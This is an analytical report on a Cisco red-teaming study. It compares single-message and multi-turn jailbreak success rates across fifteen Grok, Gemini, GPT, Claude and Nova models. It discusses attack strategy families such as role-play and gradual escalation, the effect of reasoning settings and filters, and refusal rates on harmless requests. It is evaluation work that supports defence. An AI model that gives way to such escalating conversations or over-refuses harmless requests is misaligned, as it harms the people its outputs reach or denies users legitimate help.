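A rough calculation suggests that reasoning helped more in conversations than the single-turn results would predict. Suppose an attacker sends five messages, each with the single-turn chance of success, independently of the others. With reasoning off, at least one message would succeed in 1 − 0.6585^5, or about 88%, of conversations. This is almost exactly Grok's measured rate of 88.30%, so repeated attempts alone could be enough to produce it.

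With reasoning on, the same calculation gives about 75%, far above the measured 43.47%, perhaps because a model that refused the first message was more likely to refuse later ones. The calculation is crude because the two tests used different prompts and the number of turns is unknown, so the close match with reasoning off may be a coincidence.

Even with reasoning turned on, Grok had the third-highest multi-turn attack success rate in the report, at 43.47%. Twelve models had lower rates, and the closest of them, Amazon's Nova Micro, was more than 12 points lower.

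In its own safety tests, Microsoft also found the non-reasoning version of Grok less safe than the other models it had evaluated and sold in the same way, with "significantly higher jailbreak success rates". Microsoft warns that the protections it requires will probably not remove all the risks. On its page for the reasoning version, it also reports lower scores for Grok 4.1 on safety and jailbreak benchmarks. These tests support Cisco's finding that Grok was easier to attack than most competing models, but Microsoft gives no figures on either page that would show how much reasoning helps.

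### Disclosing what a setting does to safety

Conley and Chang want AI companies to document how settings affect safety, alongside the capability scores they already publish. They list reasoning modes, how strictly a model follows its system prompt, temperature (how random its wording is) and guardrail levels. The May report has evidence only for the effect of reasoning, though the other settings could plausibly matter as much.

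Cisco's summary of the report adds that, to the researchers' knowledge, no public benchmark or model card (a developer's description of a model and its test results) shows a safety difference this large between settings. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) does report safety results with reasoning on and off for a closely related model, but the differences were small and in the opposite direction.

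| xAI's own test of Grok 4.1 | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 5% | 7% |
| The same, with a jailbreak in the user's message | 0% | 2% |
| The same, with a jailbreak in the system prompt | 0% | 2% |
| Harmful tasks carried out as an agent | 4% | 14% |
| Hidden instructions followed (prompt injection) | 1% | 5% |

A developer who relied on this table would have concluded that reasoning made Grok slightly less safe. The table doesn't contradict Cisco's result, because xAI tested Grok 4.1, not Grok 4.1 Fast, and included the system prompt from its finished product. Its chat tests also used only single messages. xAI's later *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) still describes a jailbreak test with single-turn templates. Publishing results for each setting would therefore be of limited use unless companies also ran multi-turn tests.

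xAI's jailbreak figures are also far below Cisco's single-turn rates of 24% and 34%. The jailbreak templates even produced fewer answers than the plain requests did. Either they were weak, or xAI counted only the extra answers that they obtained, since its stated aim was to see whether they made the model answer requests it would previously have refused.

The two companies also disagree about what a model should refuse. xAI trains Grok to refuse requests with a clear intent to break the law, while avoiding refusals on sensitive or controversial subjects. Cisco's tests include vulgar language and profanity, which are usually legal, so some of its recorded successes against Grok may be answers that xAI meant to allow. If so, the 88.30% would overstate Grok's failures on serious crimes, though Conley and Chang's published results don't show by how much. This disagreement wouldn't readily explain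 the effect of reasoning, since xAI describes a single refusal policy for both settings of Grok 4.1.

For biological weapons, xAI adds an input filter, a separate program that checks requests before the model answers. In xAI's tests, the filter missed 3% of direct requests for restricted biological knowledge and 20% when the tester added a prompt injection. These rates cover only the filter, and the model might still refuse a request that gets through. The tests also used single messages, so the rates don't measure how often an attacker would succeed in a longer conversation with Grok about bioweapons.

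Full disclosure would take a lot of testing. Grok 4.3, a later model, has four levels of reasoning effort, so a company would have to measure four multi-turn rates for that setting alone. If each of the four kinds of setting on Conley and Chang's list had three choices, there would be 81 combinations. A company could limit the work by testing only its default settings and the combinations it expects to be least safe.

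Conley and Chang cite Anthropic's public Risk Reports as a step towards greater openness, but note that the reports focus on catastrophic capabilities and don't give detailed attack rates.

### Gemini 3 Pro in single messages and in conversation

About 363 of the 2,006 single-message attacks worked on Gemini 3 Pro, an attack success rate of 18.10%. In the multi-turn test, about 342 of 466 attacks worked, or 73.35%. The 55.25-point gap between the two rates is the largest of the 15, but only 1.1 points larger than the gap for Grok with reasoning off. The margin of error on that difference is more than five points, so the two models are effectively tied on this measure.

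Gemini 3 Pro had a lower ASR than Amazon's three Nova models in single-turn tests, where the Nova rates ranged from 34.05% to 64.91%, but a higher ASR in multi-turn tests. The Nova models' multi-turn rates ranged from 7.89% to 30.85%, all less than half of Gemini's. Compared with Nova 2 Lite, Gemini's ASR was about half as high in single-turn tests and more than nine times as high in multi-turn tests.

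The better choice depends partly on what the buyer is building. The multi-turn rate is more relevant for a customer-service chatbot, because an attacker can respond to a refusal by trying a different approach. For a tool that sorts incoming emails one at a time and never replies, the single-turn rate is a closer match. But an attacker who can see the results could still send several emails, and neither of Cisco's tests measures that directly.

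Gemini 3 Pro had the tenth-lowest single-turn attack success rate of the 15 tested, about five times the highest rate for any Claude model, and Grok without reasoning ranked 13th. Cisco's summary generously describes both results as strong-looking. A buyer concerned about jailbreaks already had reason to prefer most of the OpenAI and Anthropic models. Although Gemini didn't look safe on the single-turn test, its result gave little warning that nearly three in four multi-turn attacks would succeed.

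Repeated attempts could explain much of the increase. If each message had an independent 18.10% chance of success, an attacker would succeed in about 63% of five-message conversations and about 75% of seven-message conversations. The second figure is slightly above the measured rate. The attacks may therefore have lasted longer than five turns, or building up a conversation may have worked better than sending separate messages.

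Conley and Chang list Gemini 3 Pro once and don't name its reasoning setting. Its success rate might change with the setting, as Grok's did, but their results don't show in which direction.

### Whether one kind of attack was responsible

Cisco groups its multi-turn attacks into five strategy families, such as role-play and gradual escalation. Grok with reasoning off had consistently high rates under all five, which Conley and Chang interpret as a broad weakness in conversation. This consistency follows partly from its overall ASR of 88.30%. If the attacks were evenly divided among the families, the least successful family must have had an ASR of at least 41.5%, which is the figure if the other four were all at 100%.

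Blocking a single kind of attack would therefore have helped Grok only modestly. If role-play attacks made up a fifth of the total and xAI had blocked all of them but no others, the overall attack success rate would have fallen by at most 20 points, to about 68%, still the second-highest in the report.

Conley and Chang don't describe a similar pattern for Gemini 3 Pro in their discussion, and its overall attack success rate of 73.35% doesn't show whether there is one. Gemini could have resisted every attack in one family and failed about 92% of those in the other four, or it could have failed about 73% in each of the five. In the first case, Google could use its defence against that one family as a standard for its other defences, while the second would suggest a more general problem.

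### Replies and later versions

xAI and Google did not immediately respond when Cybersecurity Dive asked for comment on the May report, and neither did the other three developers. No later reply from xAI or Google has turned up.

Both companies had already withdrawn the models from their own developer services when Cisco published the report. xAI retired the two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast on 15 May 2026, 12 days before publication, according to xAI's *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026*. Grok 4.3 now answers requests that use the old names, with low reasoning effort for the old reasoning version and none for the other. A developer who left the old name in a program has therefore been using a model that the May report didn't cover, possibly without noticing.

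In *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, Google set 9 March as the end date for the preview version of Gemini 3 Pro and told developers to move to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini was also one of the three chatbots in the July test described by The Next Web, and that test may well have used a later version than the one in the May report.

Cisco has continued to test Grok. The August 2026 data file from Cisco's leaderboard lists Grok 4.20, 4.3 and 4.5, but its only Gemini model is still Gemini 3 Pro.

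FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, tested newer models from both companies with a different method in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (29 July 2026). It estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a "universal jailbreak", a reusable attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. The tests covered help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were the weakest of the four models tested, and each cost less than $300 to break. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000.

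These costs can't be converted into attack success rates, and FAR.AI tested the developers' safeguards, which can include filters and monitors as well as the model's own training. But the results suggest that xAI and Google had not solved the problem by replacing the models in Cisco's report. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to develop an attack that obtained harmful information in every subject area tested, including biology. The cheapest area was cyberattacks, at $24, and FAR.AI's announcement gives no separate price for biology.

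## OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models: low single-turn rates that rise in conversation

Single-message attacks rarely worked on the larger OpenAI and Anthropic models in the May report. Attackers who could continue the conversation succeeded much more often, about one time in four against GPT-5.4 and between one in nine and one in six against the five Claude models.

### The four GPT models

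Of the 2,006 single messages Cisco sent to GPT-5.4, 55 worked (2.74%), compared with about 115 of 466 multi-turn attacks (24.68%). For the older GPT-5.2, the figures were 95 messages (4.74%) and about 110 attacks (23.50%).

GPT-5.4 was therefore better than GPT-5.2 at refusing single messages. The difference of 2.0 percentage points has a margin of error of about ±1.2 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. In conversation, GPT-5.4's rate was 1.2 points higher, but the margin is about ±5.5 points, so it could be slightly better or slightly worse than GPT-5.2, or no different.

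OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports a large improvement in jailbreak scores from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 and a small one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. Before releasing GPT-5.4, the company replaced its jailbreak benchmark with a harder multi-turn one, in which attackers probe, adapt and escalate. Cisco's result doesn't contradict the small improvement, because 466 attacks per model are too few to detect it.

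OpenAI also used the multi-turn benchmark to test GPT-5.4's successor. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a worst-case score for the model's defence, which isn't comparable with Cisco's ASR.

Multi-turn attacks worked about half as often on the two smaller models as on the full GPT-5.4, succeeding 12.18% of the time on GPT-5.4 Mini and 12.61% of the time on GPT-5.4 Nano. Chance doesn't explain the difference of about 12 points, because the margin of error would be about ±11 points even if all the attacks in a conversation succeeded or failed together.

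The smaller models, Mini and Nano, each had an estimated single-turn ASR of about 9.6%, 3.5 times the rate for GPT-5.4.

Conley and Chang call the GPT-5.4 family "internally split" but do not explain why. Mini and Nano may have been less able to produce answers that met the attacker's goal. The single-turn results count against this, since both models gave more such answers than GPT-5.4 did. But a conversation is more demanding, because an attacker who splits a request into parts needs a model that can keep track of them, and a small model may not be able to.

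Nano's multi-turn rate was almost the same as Mini's, though it should have been clearly lower if capability were the whole explanation. Mini comes close to the full GPT-5.4 on several benchmarks, while Nano is the smallest and cheapest version, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4 mini and nano*. OpenAI may also have trained the small models differently to refuse requests, but Cisco's results can't show whether it did.

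Reasoning settings would not explain the split if Cisco kept the defaults. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 run without reasoning unless a developer turns it on, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*. OpenAI's product pages *GPT-5.4 mini* and *GPT-5.4 nano* list the same default. Conley and Chang don't say which setting they used.

If all four models ran without reasoning, their rates might be lower with it on, as Grok's was. OpenAI says in the system card that reasoning helps its models resist attempts to bypass safety rules. OpenAI's jailbreak results are for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the reasoning version, so OpenAI and Cisco may have tested the same model under different settings.

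The gaps between single-turn and multi-turn rates for OpenAI's models ranged from about 3 to 22 points, which complicates a pattern that Cisco describes in its summary. Companies that publicly emphasize capability tended to have wider gaps, and companies that emphasize safety tended to have narrower ones, but OpenAI's public emphasis can't explain differences between its own models.

### Why "ninefold" and "22 points" describe the same change

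Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.74% of the time as single messages and 24.68% of the time in conversation. Conley and Chang describe this as a ninefold increase, and it is also an increase of about 22 percentage points.

| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Increase in points | Multi-turn ÷ single-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | 21.94 | 9.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | 8.97 | 5.1 |
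| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | 18.76 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.64% | 16.20% | 12.56 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | 55.25 | 4.1 |

A low single-turn rate makes the ratio of multi-turn to single-turn success larger. Gemini 3 Pro has the smallest ratio in the table, although its rate rose by more percentage points than any other model's. Its single-turn rate of 18.10% couldn't have risen ninefold, because the result would exceed 100%. Claude Opus 4.5 has a larger ratio than Gemini, but multi-turn attacks on Gemini succeeded more than six times as often.

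A few more or fewer single-turn successes can also change the ratio considerably. If 27 messages had worked on GPT-5.4 instead of 55, the ratio would have been 18, even though the risk from a multi-turn attack would be the same. Allowing for chance in both rates, the 95% interval for GPT-5.4's ratio is about 6.6 to 12.

Improving a model can make its ratio look worse. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the ratio rose from 5.0 to 9.0, mostly because the newer model refused more single messages. The ratio shows how much a single-turn score understates the risk in conversation, while the multi-turn rate measures that risk directly.

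As with Gemini 3 Pro, repeated attempts could explain part of the increase. If each of five messages independently had the single-turn chance of success, at least one would succeed in about 13% of conversations with GPT-5.4, a little over half the measured multi-turn rate.

The same calculation gives about 22% for GPT-5.2, close to the measured 23.50%, but about 40% for Mini and Nano, more than three times their measured rates. The small models seem to have resisted later messages better than expected from their single-turn results, although the two tests used different prompts.

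### The five Claude models

Anthropic's models had single-turn rates between 2.19% and 3.64%. Their multi-turn rates were 11.16% for Opus 4.5, 12.97% for Sonnet 4.5, 13.36% for Sonnet 4.6, 13.53% for Haiku 4.5 and 16.20% for Opus 4.6. Conley and Chang recommend a manual review when the gap between the two rates is above 15 points, which is true of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 but none of the five Anthropic models.

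The Claude family as a whole had the narrowest gaps in the test, as SiliconANGLE reported, but GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano, at an estimated 3 points, had narrower gaps than any individual Claude model.

Repeated attempts could account for nearly all of the increase in the two Opus models. If each message succeeded independently at the single-turn rate, five messages would succeed at least once in about 10.5% of conversations with Opus 4.5 and about 17% with Opus 4.6, both within one percentage point of the measured rates. Conversation may still have given the attacker some other advantage, but the results can be explained without one.

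The differences between Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 are too small to distinguish from chance. Their rates span 0.56 percentage points, or two or three attacks out of 466, and the margin of error on the difference between any two is about ±4.4 points. Cisco would need roughly 28,000 attacks per model to show that a 0.56-point difference was real.

### Whether Opus 4.6 is easier to attack than Opus 4.5

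The newer Opus model had a multi-turn ASR 5.04 points higher than the older one, with about 75 successful attacks compared with 52. If the attacks were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be ±4.4 points, so the gap would be slightly larger than chance normally produces.

The difference would fall within the margin if the outcomes of attacks in the same conversation had a correlation of only 0.08. With a correlation of 0.3, the margin would grow to about ±6.4 points, and if the attacks in each conversation all succeeded or failed together, it would be about ±9.6.

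These wider margins may overstate the uncertainty. Attacks in one conversation may succeed together because their goal is easy to reach, and it would probably be easy with both versions of Opus. If both models faced the same goals, that part of the clustering would largely cancel out when the two are compared.

Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 also have the lowest and highest rates of the five Claude models. If all five were equally vulnerable and the attacks were independent, the highest and lowest rates would still differ by at least 5 points about one time in six by chance. The difference between the two Opus versions is therefore weaker evidence for a reader who noticed it only because it stood out than for one who had planned to compare them.

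The single-turn test gives stronger evidence, with 73 messages working on Opus 4.6 and 44 on Opus 4.5, a difference of 1.45 percentage points with a margin of error of about ±1.0. Attacks succeeded more often on Opus 4.6 in both of Cisco's tests, so it was probably somewhat easier to attack, though the multi-turn data leave the size of the difference very uncertain.

### Anthropic's own comparison

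Anthropic compared the same two models in its system card for Opus 4.6. For the multi-turn test, its policy experts wrote 98 cases across ten risk areas, including cyber harm, deadly weapons and influence operations. Anthropic used another Claude model to simulate the user and ran each case ten times, producing nearly 1,000 conversations. It found no statistically significant difference between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 in any area.

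This doesn't rule out a difference as large as the one Cisco measured, because each area averaged only about 100 conversations. For suicide and self-harm, for example, Opus 4.6 responded appropriately in 82% of conversations and Opus 4.5 in 86%, but each rate had a margin of error of 10 or 11 points, which is too wide to detect a 5-point difference.

Anthropic's single-turn test was much larger, with 70,000 harmful requests that it had reworded to make their intent less obvious. Anthropic also sent the models 70,000 harmless requests, many with elaborate justifications, to see how often they refused unnecessarily. This comparison did not include Sonnet 4.6.

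| Model | Harmful requests without a harmless reply (Anthropic) | Harmless requests refused (Anthropic) | Multi-turn ASR (Cisco) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.72% | 0.83% | 11.16% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 1.60% | 8.50% | 12.97% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 1.38% | 6.01% | 13.53% |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.82% | 0.04% | 16.20% |

Opus 4.5 did slightly better than Opus 4.6 on the harmful requests. The difference was statistically significant because the sample was large, but Anthropic found no meaningful difference in safety when it examined the replies. The failure rates in Anthropic's tests are lower than Cisco's 2.19% and 3.64%, as expected, because Cisco deliberately included prompts with a high success rate.

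Opus 4.6 almost never refused a harmless request, and this willingness may have made it easier to attack. Anthropic writes that the model tends to take technical questions at face value and sometimes gives details before the user's intent is clear. In the multi-turn biology tests, Opus 4.6 scored slightly lower than Opus 4.5 because it more often gave helpful information early on, before recognizing signs of bad intent. Anthropic says this information was high-level and couldn't directly enable harm.

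However, the rest of the table doesn't show a simple trade-off between helpfulness and safety. Sonnet 4.5 refused about ten times as many harmless requests as Opus 4.5 but was no harder to attack in Cisco's test. If willingness to answer did hurt Opus 4.6, the problem was probably the specific habit of giving details too early, which an attacker can exploit by escalating gradually.

Anthropic also ran the single-turn test with and without extended thinking, its name for a reasoning mode. Thinking reduced Opus 4.5's failure rate from 0.87% to 0.58%, but nearly doubled Haiku 4.5's, from 0.95% to 1.81%. Conley and Chang don't say which setting they used for Claude either.

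### Replies and finished apps

No response by OpenAI or Anthropic to the May report has turned up since Cybersecurity Dive asked them for comment. Their system cards, published before the report, show that both companies had already run their own multi-turn tests.

The GPT and Claude rates are for base models, not the finished ChatGPT and Claude apps. OpenAI estimated that about one in 2,100 replies from GPT-5.4 Thinking would break its harassment policy in typical user conversations. That estimate also covers only the model, and OpenAI expects a lower rate in the finished product because other safety layers catch some of the bad replies. It does not say how many of Cisco's attacks those layers would stop.

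Anthropic likewise changed the system prompt of its Claude.ai app to address some of the weaknesses it had found in Opus 4.6, particularly in answers to technical questions. Developers who use the model through the API don't automatically get those instructions, so Cisco's rates are more relevant to them than to people using the app.

The missing layers may matter more for biological weapons than for most subjects. OpenAI treated GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, which triggers additional safeguards. Cisco's results may not reflect any of those safeguards that work outside the model.

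In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI credits the strongest safeguards it tested, those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to more than a year of investment in layered defences. Individual attacks may still have worked on both models, since an attack that succeeded on 12% of requests would have fallen far short of FAR.AI's threshold for a universal jailbreak.

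## Amazon's Nova models: lower success rates in conversation than in single messages

Amazon's three Nova models were the only ones in the May report that resisted attacks better in conversation than in single messages. Attacks on Nova 2 Lite succeeded 34.05% of the time in single messages and 7.89% in conversation, the lowest multi-turn rate of the 15 models. The success rate fell from 63.61% to 28.87% for Nova Lite and from 64.91% to 30.85% for Nova Micro.

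In the November study of eight open-weight models, by contrast, multi-turn rates were two to ten times as high as single-turn rates, according to Cisco. Conley and Chang call Nova 2 Lite "the genuinely interesting outlier" but don't explain its result.

Chance doesn't explain the drop either. Nova 2 Lite's rate fell by 26.16 points, with a margin of error of about 3 points, or about 6 if all the attacks in a conversation succeeded or failed together. The other two models' rates each fell by more than 34 points.

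Nova 2 Lite belongs to a newer generation than Nova Lite and Nova Micro. Its rate was about half of Nova Lite's in the single-turn test and about a quarter in the multi-turn test. Nova Micro's rates were nearly the same as Nova Lite's in both tests.

### Why extra turns should not help the model

In a multi-turn test, an attacker can open with the strongest single message available and stop if it works. The best success rate possible over several turns therefore can't be lower than the best rate with one message, and it should usually be higher because the attacker can try again after a refusal.

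| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Chance that at least one of five independent messages works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% (683 of 2,006) | 7.89% (about 37 of 466) | about 88% |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% (1,276 of 2,006) | 28.87% (about 135 of 466) | over 99% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% (1,302 of 2,006) | 30.85% (about 144 of 466) | over 99% |

The last column assumes that each message has the single-turn chance of success. For five independent tries to produce Nova 2 Lite's measured 7.89%, each message would need a success rate of about 1.6%, roughly a twentieth of the single-turn rate.

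Nova's ASR can be lower in conversation than in single messages because an ASR measures only the attacks a tester made, not the best attacks available. Cisco's multi-turn attacks must have been less effective against Nova than the single messages, or must have had goals that were harder to reach.

But the other 12 entries had higher attack success rates in conversation than in single messages, so an explanation also has to account for what was different about Nova. The clearest contrast is with Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning. Cisco's single messages worked 685 times on Grok and 683 times on Nova 2 Lite, but in conversation Grok had the highest success rate of the 15 entries and Nova 2 Lite had the lowest.

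### Different prompts and goals

Cisco used separate sets of prompts for the two tests. A data file from Cisco's leaderboard sorts single-turn prompts into 21 content types and 55 procedures, while multi-turn attacks have 96 content categories and five strategy families. The single-turn set may have contained more requests that Nova models readily answer.

Easier single-turn requests alone can't explain the reversal, because they would have raised every model's single-turn rate. The single-turn prompts would also have to be especially effective against Nova. That would fit the totals, in which the three Nova models account for about 58% of single-turn successes across the 15 models but only about 16% of multi-turn successes.

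Many of the single-turn procedures disguise the text of a request, whereas the five multi-turn strategies rely mostly on persuasion and framing. A model that is poor at recognizing disguised requests but good at refusing the same requests in plain language would have a lower attack success rate in Cisco's multi-turn test than in its single-turn test, even if the conversation itself gave no protection.

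Other research shows why the choice of goals and attacks matters. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared single messages and conversations that had the same harmful goals, and the conversations succeeded more often. *APort Vault* (2026) tested AI agents that make payments, and found that extra turns greatly helped one kind of attack but made little difference to the others.

### Conversations that start mildly

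An attacker in a multi-turn conversation may never send the kind of message that works best alone. Conley and Chang report that gradual escalation, which starts with a harmless question, had the lowest success rate of the five strategy families across the 15 models (20.04%), while role-play had the highest (29.89%).

An attacker who starts a conversation mildly gives up the chance that a single harmful message would have worked. That chance was small against GPT-5.4, which refused more than 97% of the single messages, but nearly two in three against Nova Lite. This would explain why attacks on the Nova models succeeded less often in conversation than in single messages, while attacks on the GPT and Claude models succeeded more often.

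It doesn't explain the contrast with Grok, which was just as weak as Nova 2 Lite against single messages but was jailbroken in most of the conversations. Nova 2 Lite, or the service around it, must also have been good at resisting the conversations Cisco tried. Its 7.89% probably reflects some real strength, but only against that attacker and those strategies.

### Filters that customers cannot switch off

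Sambamoorthy and colleagues mention cloud providers with built-in filters without naming them, and Amazon may be one. *Amazon Nova 2 Lite*, an information sheet for customers from Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes a system that filters each request before Nova 2 Lite answers and then filters the answer before returning it. The description covers use through Bedrock, the AWS service for running AI models.

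If Conley and Chang reached the Nova models through Bedrock, their results include these filters.

AWS's *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (October 2025) announced that approved businesses could adjust moderation of safety, sensitive content, fairness and security on Nova Lite and the larger Nova Pro. No customer can change the controls that protect children and privacy. AWS's *Responsible use* also mentions "post-deployment runtime mitigations" for the first-generation models, which include Nova Lite and Nova Micro, but doesn't describe them.

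A filter could cause the reversal only if it stopped a larger share of attacks in conversation than in single messages, because stopping the same share of both would lower both rates without changing their order. This may happen because the filter can block an attack at any turn. If it blocked 30% of exchanges at random, 70% of single-message attacks would get past it, but only about 17% (0.7^5) of attacks that needed five exchanges in a row. A filter might also detect plain language more reliably than disguised text. AWS doesn't say whether its filters check each message separately or the whole conversation.

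A third of Cisco's single messages to Nova 2 Lite got past whatever filters were active. In AWS's own test of 6,400 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, the model responded safely more than 98% of the time. Much of the difference probably comes from Cisco's preference for prompts with a high success rate.

For a company that uses Nova through Bedrock, it may not matter whether the model or a filter stopped an attack, since the company gets both. The distinction matters more when comparing Nova with models that Cisco may have tested without a filter. If Cisco used the standard moderation settings on Nova Lite, a business that has relaxed them can expect attacks to succeed more often than Cisco measured.

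### A weaker model, or better training

A model that loses track of a conversation may fail to complete the attacker's goal without refusing it. This could have lowered the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Nova Lite. In the technical report for the Nova 2 family, Amazon reports a score of only 18.7% for Nova Lite on MultiChallenge, a test of how well models follow instructions over several turns. The report doesn't include a score for Nova Micro.

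Nova 2 Lite scored 76.6% on the same test, so a lack of ability is a poor explanation for its multi-turn ASR, the lowest in the report. If a lack of ability had protected the older models, the newer one should have been easier to attack in conversation, but its multi-turn ASR was about a quarter of Nova Lite's. Gemini 3 Pro's preview version scored a similar 73.6%, and Cisco's multi-turn attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 73.35% of the time.

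Nova 2 Lite also has an optional reasoning mode, and Conley and Chang don't say whether they turned it on. Reasoning might have lowered its rates, as it did for Grok. But Amazon introduced the mode with Nova 2, so it can't explain the same reversal in Nova Lite and Nova Micro.

Amazon may instead have trained its models specifically to resist attacks in conversation. It funded ten university teams for a competition described in *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (2025). Five teams built automated attackers, five built safe coding assistants, and the two groups competed against each other in multi-turn tournaments. Amazon also worked with outside partners on a method for measuring catastrophic risks in multi-turn conversations. Dupuy, Battersby and colleagues, from Amazon and the testing company Chatterbox Labs, evaluated the safety of Nova 2 while Amazon was still building it.

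This work could have contributed to Nova 2 Lite's low multi-turn rate. It is less likely to have caused the reversal, because the two first-generation models, which Amazon had already released in 2024, have even larger negative gaps.

### How Cisco counted attacks

Part of the drop could also come from how Cisco counted attacks. If each exchange counted as one attack and outcomes were independent, about 33% of conversations with Nova 2 Lite would include at least one success, which is close to its single-turn rate. For Nova Lite and Nova Micro, the share would be more than 80%, well above their single-turn rates.

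If each attack is a whole attempt, which seems more likely, the same calculation estimates how often an attacker would succeed by trying every strategy on the same goal. The outcomes are probably not independent, so the true shares would be lower. Even so, someone who tried all five strategies against Nova 2 Lite might succeed nearly as often as someone who sent one of Cisco's single messages, but with much more work.

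### Which explanations Cisco could check

Conley and Chang could test several of these explanations without running new attacks. Some subjects, including hate speech and disinformation, appear in both sets of prompts. If Conley and Chang sorted the roughly 1,400 multi-turn attacks on the three Nova models into the 21 single-turn content types, each type would have about 67 attacks on average. At a success rate of 25%, the 95% margin of error would be about ±10 points, which is small enough to tell whether a drop of 26 to 35 points remains when the subject is the same.

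The single-turn and multi-turn tests differ in more than subject, so Cisco would also need to compare the single-turn procedures. If most of Nova's failures came from disguised text, and the attack success rate for plainly worded requests was close to the multi-turn rate, the choice of prompts would explain most of the reversal. Conley and Chang have the procedure labels for every single-turn message, but the text of their report doesn't give Nova's rate for each procedure.

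They also recorded how many turns each conversation lasted. The turn counts and messages together could show how often an attacker stated the full request and how Nova replied when one did. If attackers rarely stated it, mild openings would be a stronger explanation for the lower success rates in conversation.

The success flag records both refusals and failed attempts to help as failed attacks, so it can't show whether the older models were too weak to complete the goals. Someone would have to read a sample of the replies to find out.

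The effect of filters is harder to isolate. AWS says that when Nova 2 Lite blocks a prompt, it returns a message saying it can't respond, so Cisco could count any such standard messages in its records. But a model can write a similar refusal itself, and Cisco can't tell from the records what the model would have answered without the filter. Amazon could run the same attacks with the filters off, which outside testers probably can't do.

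A small new test would be more decisive. Cisco could open new conversations with the 683 messages that worked on Nova 2 Lite and continue only when the model refused. A multi-turn success rate far above 7.89% would show that the original attackers had missed an easy way to succeed. If the model refused most of the messages on the second try, the single-turn result would be less reliable than it looks.

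### Why 7.89% does not make Nova 2 Lite the safest model

Nova 2 Lite performed best only in the multi-turn test, though Cybersecurity Dive called it the best-performing model. About a third of Cisco's single-message attacks succeeded against it. An attacker who has such a message doesn't need a conversation, and can start a new chat if the first attempt fails.

Nova 2 Lite's lead in the multi-turn test is also uncertain. Claude Opus 4.5's attack success rate was 3.27 points higher, but the margin of error on the difference is about ±3.8 points even if every attack was independent. Single messages worked on Nova 2 Lite more than 15 times as often as on Claude Opus 4.5, so on Cisco's evidence Claude is the safer of the two.

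Conley and Chang's rule of reviewing any model with a gap above 15 points covers all three Nova models, although their gaps are negative. This is sensible, because a large negative gap is a sign that the multi-turn test left out attacks that work. A buyer should treat 7.89% as the success rate of Cisco's conversational attacks alone, and assume that an attacker who can use any method could succeed at least as often as the single messages did.

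### Amazon's response and its tests on biological weapons

Amazon does not appear to have replied to the May report. Its published safety results for Nova 2 Lite predate the report and don't address the finding that success rates were lower in conversation than in single messages.

Amazon reports that it assessed the risk of its models aiding biological weapons through benchmarks of hazardous knowledge and laboratory reasoning, attacks by testers, and studies of how much the models would help someone pursuing such weapons. It worked with an outside assessor, Nemesys Insights, and concluded that Nova 2 remained below its critical threshold for helping to spread chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

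That threshold concerns how much dangerous help the model could provide, not how often an attacker can get past its safeguards. A model with little dangerous knowledge could pass Amazon's assessment and still answer many questions it should refuse. Amazon's technical report gives no attack success rate for bioweapon requests to Nova 2 Lite.

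## How the fifteen models compare

Conley and Chang sort the 15 entries in the May report into three bands by multi-turn attack success rate (ASR). The high band contains Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning (88.30%) and Gemini 3 Pro (73.35%). The intermediate band runs from Grok with reasoning (43.47%) through Nova Micro, Nova Lite and GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.2 (23.50%). The other eight models are in the lower-exposure band, which runs from Claude Opus 4.6 (16.20%) to Nova 2 Lite (7.89%).

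The bands have no stated cut-off rates. The high band is clearly separate, since Gemini's rate is almost 30 points above the next highest. The line between the intermediate and lower bands is less certain. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 are 7.3 points apart, with a margin of error of about ±5.1 points if the attacks were independent and about ±7.5 if outcomes in the same conversation had a correlation of 0.3. Drawing the lines at the largest gaps would have put Grok with reasoning in a band of its own, since it is 12.6 points above Nova Micro.

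### How the order changes with the measure

The models rank differently in the single-turn test, in the multi-turn test and by the leaderboard score, in which Cisco weights resistance in the two tests equally. The May rates give these scores for three very different models:

- Claude Opus 4.5: (97.81 + 88.84) / 2 = 93.3
- Nova 2 Lite: (65.95 + 92.11) / 2 = 79.0
- Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off: (65.85 + 11.70) / 2 = 38.8

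In the table below, rank 1 is the most resistant model. A range of ranks means that the exact order is uncertain because some single-turn rates are missing or estimated. The scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano come from Shvartsman's record of the leaderboard.

| Model | Multi-turn rank | Single-turn rank | Combined score | Combined rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 1 | 93.3 | 1 |
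| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 2–5 | 92.2 | 2–4 |
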